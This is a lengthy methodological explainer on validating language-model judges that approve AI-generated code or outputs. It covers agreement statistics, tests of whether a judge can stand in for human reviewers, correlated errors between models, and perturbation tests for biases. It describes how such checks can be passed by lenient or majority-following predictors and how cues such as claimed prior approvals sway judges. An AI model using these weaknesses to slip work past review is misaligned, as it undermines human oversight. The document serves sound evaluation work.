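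The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is, but balanced accuracy weights the errors only by the share of outputs that are bad. When 10% of outputs are bad, one false approval lowers it as much as nine false rejections. In the running example, a false approval is as bad as 25 false rejections.

Any single figure can fail to show which way a predictor errs. A third predictor that approved 754 of the good outputs and 10 of the bad ones would have the same kappa as X, 0.46, but it would make 10 false approvals and 146 false rejections, compared with X's 60 and 20. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that swapping the two error counts leaves percent agreement, kappa and F1 unchanged, so none of them shows whether a judge is lenient or strict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the false-accept and false-reject rates for each line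 of a grading checklist.

Leniency matters more for an approval predictor than for many other judges. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a language-model judge marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.69. Its main error was passing answers that the humans failed. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the preferable direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models, but in a review pipeline those errors would be false approvals. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language-model judges were also more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 medical answers.

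### Several reviewers, graded verdicts and scores

Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, takes any number and allows for missing verdicts, so it suits a panel whose members each judged only part of the sample. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the raters' verdicts together. For X and Y, alpha is 0.46 and 0.65, the same as kappa to two decimals. The two measures are close but not equivalent for two raters with complete data, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the raters' approval rates while kappa keeps them separate, which is why the program that approves everything has an alpha of −0.05 instead of zero.

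Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters if every item has the same number of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on accept-or-reject data it differs from alpha by about 0.001 for three raters, 100 items and a kappa of 0.6, so there is no point in reporting both. Including the predictor in the same calculation as three reviewers gives a figure that mostly reflects how much the reviewers agree with one another, so the predictor needs its own comparison with the reference verdict.

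Some reviews have graded verdicts, such as reject, revise and accept. Ordinary kappa treats "revise" against "accept" as being as serious as "reject" against "accept". For this reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. Linear weights make a two-step disagreement twice as serious as a one-step one, and quadratic weights make it four times as serious.

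For example, suppose a panel accepts 60 outputs, asks for revision of 20 and rejects 20. Two predictors each agree with the panel on 80 outputs and use each verdict as often as the panel does. The first confuses "accept" with "revise" 20 times, and the second confuses "accept" with "reject" 20 times, in both cases ten times in each direction. Both have an ordinary kappa of 0.64. With linear weights, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.50. With quadratic weights, the first scores 0.84 and the second 0.38.

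The weighted figures are fair if the verdict is advice to an author. But if accepted outputs go straight into use, both predictors would let through ten that the panel didn't accept. To check that decision, an evaluator should merge "revise" and "reject", then count the errors between "accept" and the merged category.

Weighting doesn't remove the paradox either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), raters of legal summaries gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

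When the predictor and the reviewers give numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders even when its scores are far from theirs. A predictor that marks everything two points too high would rank the outputs in the same order as the reviewers but approve many that they would fail. *BenGER* therefore also reports the average size of the error and the kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

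### Redundant figures and missing answers

When there are only two possible verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, as Rao and Callison-Burch show. For Kendall's, this is true of the usual version, which corrects for ties. A validation report that lists all five gives the false impression of five separate checks.

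Kappa equals this common value when the predictor and the panel approve the same share of outputs, and is closer to zero otherwise. For X, the common value is 0.48 and kappa is 0.46, because X approves 94% of outputs and the panel approves 90%. A reader can see the difference in approval rates more directly by comparing the rates themselves.

Missing answers can change every figure. A predictor may reply "ask a person", time out or return something unreadable. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 24 papers on language-model judges and found that researchers handled ties, invalid outputs and abstentions in different ways, and hardly ever explained the choice. They work through an example with 100 items, in which the judge and the human could each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess":

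| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

Leaving out items where either side abstains measures how well the predictor does when both it and the reviewers give an answer. This is sensible for a predictor that escalates its hard cases, but the evaluator also has to report how many cases it left out. Otherwise a predictor could raise its score by declining every difficult case. Counting an abstention as a rejection makes sense only if the pipeline treats it as one.

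Pooling different kinds of work can also inflate the score. Suppose a predictor handles 500 code changes, of which 90% are good, and 500 shell commands, of which 10% are good. It approves every change and rejects every command without reading any of them. Its kappa is zero within each group, but over all 1,000 outputs its agreement is 90%, its kappa is 0.80, and its balanced accuracy is 0.90. Only separate scores for changes and commands show that the predictor has learned just which kind of output is usually bad.

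### The 80% claim and the test of 21 judges

People often repeat that language models agree with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another. The figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six chatbots answered the 80 questions of a test called MT-Bench. Then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers.

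On the first round of questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time when Zheng and colleagues left out ties (859 votes) and 66% when they included them (1,343 votes). The better-known 85% therefore leaves out more than a third of the comparisons. Because they also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places, the 85% excludes those inconsistent verdicts too.

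Agreement also rose with the difference between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones, so a sample with more unequal pairs would have produced higher overall agreement. The task was to choose the better of two answers, not to accept or reject a single answer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reliability without Validity*, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human choices 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues say raw agreement overstates the judges' ability by the gap between the two measures, which is 34 to 41 points.

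Chance probably explains only about half of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, as one would expect with three equally common verdicts. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, far above the highest kappa they report on MT-Bench, 0.51. A kappa of 0.48, which they describe as typical of a judge with 85% agreement, corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 would then come from the ties, and 17 from the correction for chance.

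With two balanced classes and no ties, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, nearly meets these conditions. Its average gap between percent agreement and kappa was about 10 points, and correcting for chance alone would produce a gap of about 9.

RewardBench's usual format always puts the preferred response first, so all the reference labels are identical and every judge gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order to avoid this. A validation sample without any bad outputs has the same problem.

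The changes in rank matter more for anyone choosing a predictor. A judge's agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench was little guide to how well it spotted wrong answers on JudgeBench, the third benchmark, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this movement must be noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close together. On JudgeBench, though, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's 0.28 is clearly poor.

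The tests date from spring 2026, and the researchers suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so current judges may do better.

Agreement figures near 80% are common elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Such percentages are hard to compare without the counts behind them. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge agreed with the second reviewer 87.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests whether AI responses violate a set of rules, reports slightly lower agreement (86.7%) but a higher kappa (0.71).

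### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Both of those papers call their result "substantial" agreement. The word comes from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary.

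*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against such labels. How much agreement is enough depends on the use, and a level that suits a runner's heart-rate monitor may be too low for a hospital's. Researchers also apply the scale to statistics it wasn't made for, and they usually ignore the margin of error.

The running example shows that the labels are of little use for judging a predictor. Y's agreement goes from "slight" to "substantial" to "almost perfect" as the base rate goes from 1% to 10% to 50%. X's agreement is "moderate" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1. The program that approves everything is also "almost perfect" by AC1.

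This happens in published work too. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) used three language-model judges to check whether answers about contested events were closer to the factual account or a revisionist one. The judges agreed with one another 77.7% of the time, and about 77.6% of their labels fell in the same category. They report an AC1 of 0.656 and call it "substantial", but the same figures give a kappa of about 0.36, which is only "fair".

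Gwet proposed a partial remedy, which *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies to a survey of stakeholders. The researcher picks the highest label that the coefficient reaches with 95% confidence. If an evaluator had measured Y's kappa of 0.65 on only 100 outputs, that kappa would count as "moderate". This method accounts for the margin of error, but the boundaries between labels are still arbitrary.

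Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. His advice comes from content analysis, in which people sort texts or broadcasts into categories, and concerns whether their labels are consistent enough to analyse. *RECOM* (2026) applies the 0.80 threshold to three language models that graded answers to questions from Reddit. They passed, with alphas of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness, but those figures measure only how well the models agreed with one another, so three models that made the same mistakes would also pass.

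A high coefficient also doesn't make the predictor's verdicts interchangeable with human ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) studied what happens when researchers validate a judge on a small sample and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result. For many agreement statistics, the risk of such false findings in simulations with numerical scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

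Y has the same weakness. It approves 84% of outputs, while the panel approves 90%. If a team used Y to estimate the share of acceptable work in 10,000 similar outputs, it would get about 84% with a margin of error of less than one point, and the true figure would be far outside that margin. Adding more outputs would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people judge a random subset, and the team measures the average difference between their verdicts and the predictor's, then adds it to the predictor's overall figure. For Y, the difference would be about 6 points, which would raise the estimate to about 90%. The margin would be wider because the correction is based on a small sample.

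## Testing whether the predictor does as well as another reviewer

Whether 85% agreement with a reviewer is a good result depends on how often a second reviewer would have agreed. Human reviewers make mistakes and differ on borderline cases, which limits any predictor's score. Three statistical tests account for this when checking whether a predictor can stand in for a reviewer. A predictor that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers can still pass all three.

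### How human noise limits the score

Assume that every output has a right verdict, that each reviewer finds it 90% of the time, and that the reviewers' errors are independent and equally likely on every output. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A predictor that is right 95% of the time agrees with one of these reviewers on slightly more outputs:

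0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

If each reviewer makes the right approve-or-reject decision 90% of the time and errors are independent, two reviewers agree 82% of the time. A perfect predictor agrees with a reviewer 90% of the time, disagreeing only when the reviewer is wrong. A predictor can therefore agree with reviewers more often than they agree with one another. Small differences in agreement can also reflect large differences in accuracy. A predictor that agrees with reviewers 86% of the time makes half as many errors as one that agrees 82% of the time.

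A predictor can score above 90% only by making some of the reviewer's mistakes. At 99%, it would make at least nine in ten of them. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of a score near 100% against a single reviewer. The predictor's training data may have included the reviewer's verdicts on the test outputs, or the reviewer may have seen the predictor's verdict first. Both may also have relied on the same misleading description of a change.

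Nobody knows exactly how often real reviewers are right, but their agreement with one another limits the best possible score. Call that agreement A. If there are two possible verdicts and errors are equally likely on every output, the best score against one reviewer is

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

which is 90% when A is 82%. The limit is lower if the noise is concentrated in a few outputs. If reviewers might as well toss a coin on some outputs and always agree on the rest, the best score is A itself, because nobody can predict a coin toss. Other patterns fall between these two. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, so even the best possible forecast of one committee's decisions would have been right only 77% to 87% of the time.

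Using a majority of three reviewers as the reference raises the limit to 97.2% in the first example, but it also favors the reviewers over the predictor. Each reviewer's own vote counts toward the majority, so each reviewer agrees with it 91% of the time. An equally accurate predictor, which has no vote, agrees only 87.8% of the time. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to leave each reviewer's vote out of the reference used to score that reviewer.

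### Judges that agree with people more than people do

A predictor sometimes agrees with a reviewer more often than another reviewer does. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots reply when a user challenges their answer. A language-model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply on four questions. It agreed with an expert on 82.2% of the labels for 320 replies. A second expert labelled 100 of those replies, and the two experts agreed on 77.5% of the labels for those 100.

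The two figures come from different sets of replies, and for one of the four questions this changes the conclusion. That question was whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge matched the first expert on 70.9% of 320 replies, and the experts matched each other on 69.0% of 100. Alnasser and colleagues took this as a sign that the question was hard for everyone and the judge was not especially weak.

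But the experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge gave the same label on only 31 of those (44.9%). Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 disputed replies, it matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100. The second expert matched the first on 69, so the judge did worse than a person on the same replies. Its errors were mostly in the finer distinctions, since merging the four labels into "kept" and "dropped" raised its match with the experts' shared label to 85.2%.

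Han and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared 54 judges by having three people and every judge mark the same answers. For each judge, they measured how far its average kappa with the three people was from the people's average kappa with one another. They classed 23 judges as "human-like" (within one standard deviation of the human average) and four as "super-consistent" (more than one standard deviation above it).

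The highest kappa among those four was 0.813, against a human average of 0.801, and the standard deviation came from three numbers, one for each pair of people. The label therefore depends on a very small difference. Han and colleagues say that super-consistency could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified reading of complex cases. A high kappa doesn't distinguish between these, because a judge can score high by being more accurate than a typical person or by making the mistakes people make most often.

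### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a pass-or-fail procedure for comparing a predictor with a human reviewer. It needs at least three reviewers and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. Suppose reviewers A, B and C and a predictor have all judged the same 100 code changes.

1. Leave out A. For each change, count how many of B and C agree with the predictor and how many agree with A.
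2. Work out how often each does at least as well as the other. If they tie on 80 changes, the predictor does better on 8 and A does better on 12, the figures are 88% for the predictor and 92% for A.
3. Subtract a margin from A's figure. With a margin of 0.2, A's 92% becomes 72%. A paired t-test then checks whether the predictor's 88% is above 72% by more than luck would explain. Here the p-value is about 0.0003.
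4. Repeat this with B left out and then with C left out, and correct the three p-values for multiple testing.
5. Count the wins. The predictor passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers, which means two out of three.

The fourth step includes a correction because each extra test gives the predictor another chance to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%, even though the tests overlap. With three reviewers, a predictor that wins exactly twice must have both p-values below about 0.018 instead of the usual 0.05.

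The margin makes a large difference. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value in the example rises to about 0.09 and the predictor no longer beats A. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because researchers might give up more accuracy to avoid paying for more expensive labels. This scale is most lenient towards predictors that replace experts. A team whose experts review risky changes might reasonably want a smaller margin, since mistakes in those reviews do more harm.

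Experiments tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the source of the popular 80% claim. This may be partly because the dataset had only three experts, who judged about 80 items each. A predictor can fail the test because it is worse than the reviewers or because the sample is too small to show that it is no worse.

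Results also varied within a single task. In describing photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed the test for colour but struggled with shape. An approval predictor could similarly do well on code style and badly on security, so an evaluator should test those verdicts separately if the reviewers recorded them separately.

The basic test has a serious weakness for approval predictors because it can pass a program that approves everything when few outputs are bad. In the running example, 10% of outputs are bad, so this program is right 90% of the time. Suppose routine reviewers are also right 90% of the time, on both good and bad outputs. Each reviewer then does better than the program on about 7% of outputs and worse on about 7%, so with a margin of 0.2 and 100 outputs the program would almost always pass. A team with few bad outputs should use the modified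 version that Calderon and colleagues offer for imbalanced labels.

### The AltRA-Test

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a successor to the older test, whose three authors all contributed. The new test measures how much the reviewers agree as a group and checks whether that agreement falls when the predictor's verdict replaces one of theirs.

The calculation uses a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the original data to see how much a result varies by chance. Each round draws items at random, with repeats allowed. For each item, the program picks three human verdicts at random to form an all-human panel. It then copies the panel and replaces one verdict with the predictor's. Finally, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones.

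The mixed panels may have a slightly lower alpha. The permitted loss is 10% of the human disagreement, which Omar and colleagues define as one minus the human alpha:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, they need more than 0.89. The margin is therefore tight where people agree easily and looser where the task is subjective. (For panels of more than three the formula shrinks it, because one verdict then has less effect on the total.)

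Omar and colleagues ran 300 rounds for each predictor. A predictor passes if the mixed alpha plus the margin exceeds the human alpha in about 95% of the rounds. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks that a substitute is worse than the original by no more than an amount set in advance.

Because the program draws verdicts at random, it doesn't need to know who gave each one. This suits an organisation where dozens of people each review a few changes. The older test needs reviewers' identities and a reasonable number of items from each person, and many datasets have neither. Omar and colleagues say it also requires the same people to label every item, but the original formulas are more flexible than that, and in one of the older study's datasets the average annotator labelled only about 40% of the items.

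Alpha corrects for chance, so the AltRA-Test handles rare bad outputs better. The table shows the results of both tests for the three predictors from the running example, with routine reviewers who are right 90% of the time. All figures are long-run averages. The human alpha is 0.39 and the margin is 0.06, so a mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.33 to pass.

| | Right verdicts | Older test: predictor's lead over a reviewer | AltRA-Test: alpha of the mixed panel |
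|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90% | 0 points | 0.15 |
| X (approves 60% of bad outputs) | 92% | 1.6 points | 0.30 |
| Y (approves 10% of bad outputs) | 92% | 1.6 points | 0.41 |

All three would pass the basic version of the older test if the sample were large enough, and that test can't distinguish X from Y. Only Y would pass the AltRA-Test. Y makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer it replaces, so it raises the panel's alpha above the human level.

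Omar and colleagues checked the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the right answers and could make the predictor more or less accurate than the humans. With 200 items, 98% of the predictors that were better than the humans passed, and fewer than 5% of the worse ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the better predictors passed. The AltRA-Test passed more of the good predictors than either of the earlier tests did at the same rate of wrongly passed predictors.

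These simulations used four possible labels. The test needs more items when there are only two labels, such as accept and reject, so 100 items is a bare minimum for most approval predictors.

### The Statistical Turing Test

The other earlier procedure, which Omar and colleagues call the Statistical Turing Test, comes from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). It also compares the alpha of an all-human group with that of a mixed group, but it replaces all of one reviewer's verdicts with the predictor's, repeats this for each reviewer and averages the results.

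A predictor passes only if the two alphas are equivalent, meaning that the mixed alpha is neither much lower nor much higher than the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, a predictor with a mixed alpha of 0.68 fails. This suits a researcher who wants a model to reproduce the variety of human opinion, because an unusually consistent model would hide some of that variety. But a team checking code changes would have little reason to reject a predictor for making fewer careless mistakes than its human reviewers.

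| | Alternative Annotator Test | AltRA-Test | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The predictor and one reviewer, each against the other reviewers | Group agreement before and after swapping one verdict per item | Group agreement before and after replacing one reviewer throughout |
| Margin | 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the type of annotator | 10% of human disagreement | Based on the gap in agreement between two groups of humans |
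| Can a predictor pass if it raises agreement a lot? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs reviewers' identities | Yes | No | Yes |

For most approval predictors, the AltRA-Test is the best default of the three. The older Alternative Annotator Test is still useful when a team wants to know which reviewers the predictor fails to match.

### How often language models pass

Omar and colleagues ran the AltRA-Test on 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't process every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With prompts for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairs passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, 95 passed (47%).

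The second figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several attempts on the same items and needed only one to succeed. The best single method, a majority vote over different prompts, passed 83 times. A team that tries several prompts should choose one using one set of outputs and test it on another.

Results depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, where it had to identify the writer's sentiment, but none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasion and one about hate speech. Human disagreement doesn't explain these failures. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

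The choice of model also mattered. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. A pass on someone else's task is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will pass on yours.

In 49 of the 71 passes with step-by-step reasoning, the judge raised the panel's agreement, and in another 12 it lowered agreement by an amount within the margin. In four other cases, agreement held steady or rose, but the judge failed because the result was too uncertain.

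One dataset, CIFAR-10H, let the researchers check whether a pass means a model is as accurate as a person. It consists of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, and the true category of each is known. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

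This strongly supports the test on that kind of task. But recognising a truck is much easier than judging a code change, and people's mistakes on blurry photographs are probably closer to independent than reviewers' mistakes on a subtle bug.

The claim that about 100 items are enough also comes from these experiments. For each judge that passed with 300 items, Omar and colleagues found the smallest sample with which it would have passed. The median was 111 items. This calculation excludes judges that failed with 300 items, and a team that cares mainly about false approvals still needs a much larger sample.

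### A hard case: judging research proposals

Some verdicts require people to judge work whose quality nobody can measure yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether language models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between two AI safety research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers independently scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

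Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. After the discussions, it rose to 68% among verdicts that the researchers marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons where the two scores differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

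The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's score is clearly below the human estimate but hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that guessed would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

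The human figure is also an estimate. For each proposal, the researchers randomly picked a score from one of the two people who hadn't taken part in the relevant discussion, then counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores could come from different people, so a difference in strictness alone could reverse the preference. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The true human advantage may therefore be larger than 17 points.

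Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals answer the same question because they give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That is a difference in standards, not random noise, so better instructions might reduce it.

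Commenters on a forum copy of *TASTE* questioned whether the researchers and the model had put in enough effort. One estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Another suggested letting models debate as the humans had. More effort might improve the models' results or change the researchers' verdicts.

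A model's general ability was a poor guide to its score. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better or worse than guessing, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. An organisation therefore can't assume that upgrading its predictor's model will help it match reviewers more closely.

### Weak signals, minority views and shared errors

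All these comparisons use human agreement as the standard, so a pass means little if the humans hardly agree. In simulations of the AltRA-Test, a model that answered at random began to pass only when the human alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one random verdict with another doesn't lower the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that, including one of preferences between synthetic voices, with a human alpha of 0.01.

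Calderon and colleagues say that high disagreement among reviewers makes their test harder to pass, but a predictor that guesses at random can still pass it. If three reviewers and the predictor all tossed coins to accept or reject 100 outputs, the predictor and the reviewer it was compared with would each win on about 12.5% of outputs. With a margin of 0.2, the predictor would usually pass. Whichever test a team uses, it should report how well the reviewers agreed with each other alongside the result.

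A predictor can also pass by following the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical verdicts, a judge that always returns the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure for ranking judges. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators who applied different standards. A model that followed the larger group passed easily, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

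The same thing happened with real data. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. They then tested the models separately on 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

The reviewers in the minority may be the ones who know most about a particular risk. If one reviewer in five understands security and the other four usually approve what they can't follow, a predictor that imitates the four will pass the test, and the specialist's objections will count as noise. Running the test on specialists' verdicts alone fixes this, but it requires at least three specialists to judge each item.

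None of the tests can detect errors that the predictor shares with the reviewers, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, and a predictor scores higher for making them. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time, but all of them miss the flaws in the same 5% of outputs. A perfect predictor would agree with a reviewer 90% of the time, while one that was wrong only on that 5% would agree 95% of the time, so the evaluator would choose the less accurate predictor.

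The predictor is likely to share the reviewers' errors if it learned from their past verdicts, because it will have learned their oversights too. The predictor and the reviewers can also make the same error when they rely on the same evidence, such as a commit message that describes a change inaccurately.

Adding a second model as a check may not help much, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In the 2026 test on Colombian law, the figure was 87%. Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so the rates may differ for reviews of code or prose.

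This matters most when a language model also wrote the outputs. A coding agent may introduce a bug because it makes an error about how a library works, and a predictor built on a similar model may approve the change because it makes the same error. If the human reviewers catch the bug, the validation records a false approval, but if they miss it too, the validation counts the approval as correct. To find bugs that the predictor and the reviewers both miss, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, such as planted defects or records of later failures.

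## Testing for position, length and other biases

Evaluators can find some of a predictor's errors without collecting new human verdicts. They change one feature that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an output's length or tone, keep the content the same, and see whether the predictor's verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

### How a perturbation test works

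Researchers call the added or altered feature a cue and the procedure a perturbation test. For example, a team may worry that its predictor gives too much weight to the sentence "Two senior engineers have already approved this." The team takes a few hundred code changes, adds the sentence to a copy of each description and runs the predictor on both versions.

Some verdicts will differ for another reason, because language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The team therefore also runs the predictor a second time on every original. Lukassen and colleagues subtract these chance changes and call the result the excess:

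excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

Suppose a predictor changes 26 of 100 verdicts when the cue is added and 10 of 100 when the same input is repeated, an excess of 16 points. The cue's real effect may be larger, because chance sometimes reverses a verdict that the cue has already reversed. If the cue and chance act independently, a cue that changes a share q of verdicts on its own produces an excess of q(1 − 2r), where r is the share that changes by chance. Here r is 0.1, so q is 0.2. The cue changes 20 verdicts, then chance undoes 2 of those and changes 8 of the other 80, which leaves 18 + 8 = 26 changed. Apart from sampling error, the excess can understate a bias but cannot overstate it.

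The second run has to generate new judgments. Norman and colleagues turned off response caching for their repeat tests because a stored answer would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

Subtracting the changes that happen by chance can change which judge looks better. The median typed decision model that Lukassen and colleagues tested was more robust than the median language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw share of changed verdicts. It was more robust in only three after the subtraction, because the typed models almost never changed a verdict by chance and so had little to subtract.

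A very consistent predictor can also have an excess that is real but too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points. Of 88 combinations of a typed model and a test, 81 had a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met this condition.

A control helps identify what caused the change. In one test, a note gave the identity of the assistant that had written an answer, such as "female" or "refugee". The median excess for the typed models was 3 points, but a control note saying "software engineer" produced 4, so the effect came from adding a note, not from the identity it named.

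A program that approves everything passes all these tests, because its verdict never changes. The evaluator therefore also needs to test changes that should alter the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues introduced flaws into the reasoning of the better of two answers and counted how often the judge still chose that answer. After correcting for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 35% of the flaws, and the 2026 language-model judges missed 2% to 10%.

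*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that builds and runs both kinds of test for any combination of model and grading instructions. The tool can change an answer's formatting, wording or length, or alter the answer so that the correct verdict changes. In preliminary trials of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on every benchmark. The tool can test verdicts on single outputs, which is what most approval predictors give. The studies in the rest of this section asked judges to choose between two answers, so their figures are only a rough guide to how an accept-or-reject predictor will behave.

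### Putting the cue on good and bad answers

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models and seven language-model judges with material from CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases. Two of the language-model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, represented the judges of 2024, and the other five dated from 2026. The researchers instructed every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

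The length and tone tests used maths and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo had written two correct answers to each, one clearer than the other. Most of the other tests used 439 general questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from public datasets.

The table shows how often the median judge chose the better answer before and after the researchers added a cue:

| Cue | Judges | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
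|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Typed models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| | Language models of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | Typed models | 99% | 100% | 42% |
| | Language models of 2026 | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Padding | Typed models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| | Language models of 2026 | 97% | 98% | 85% |

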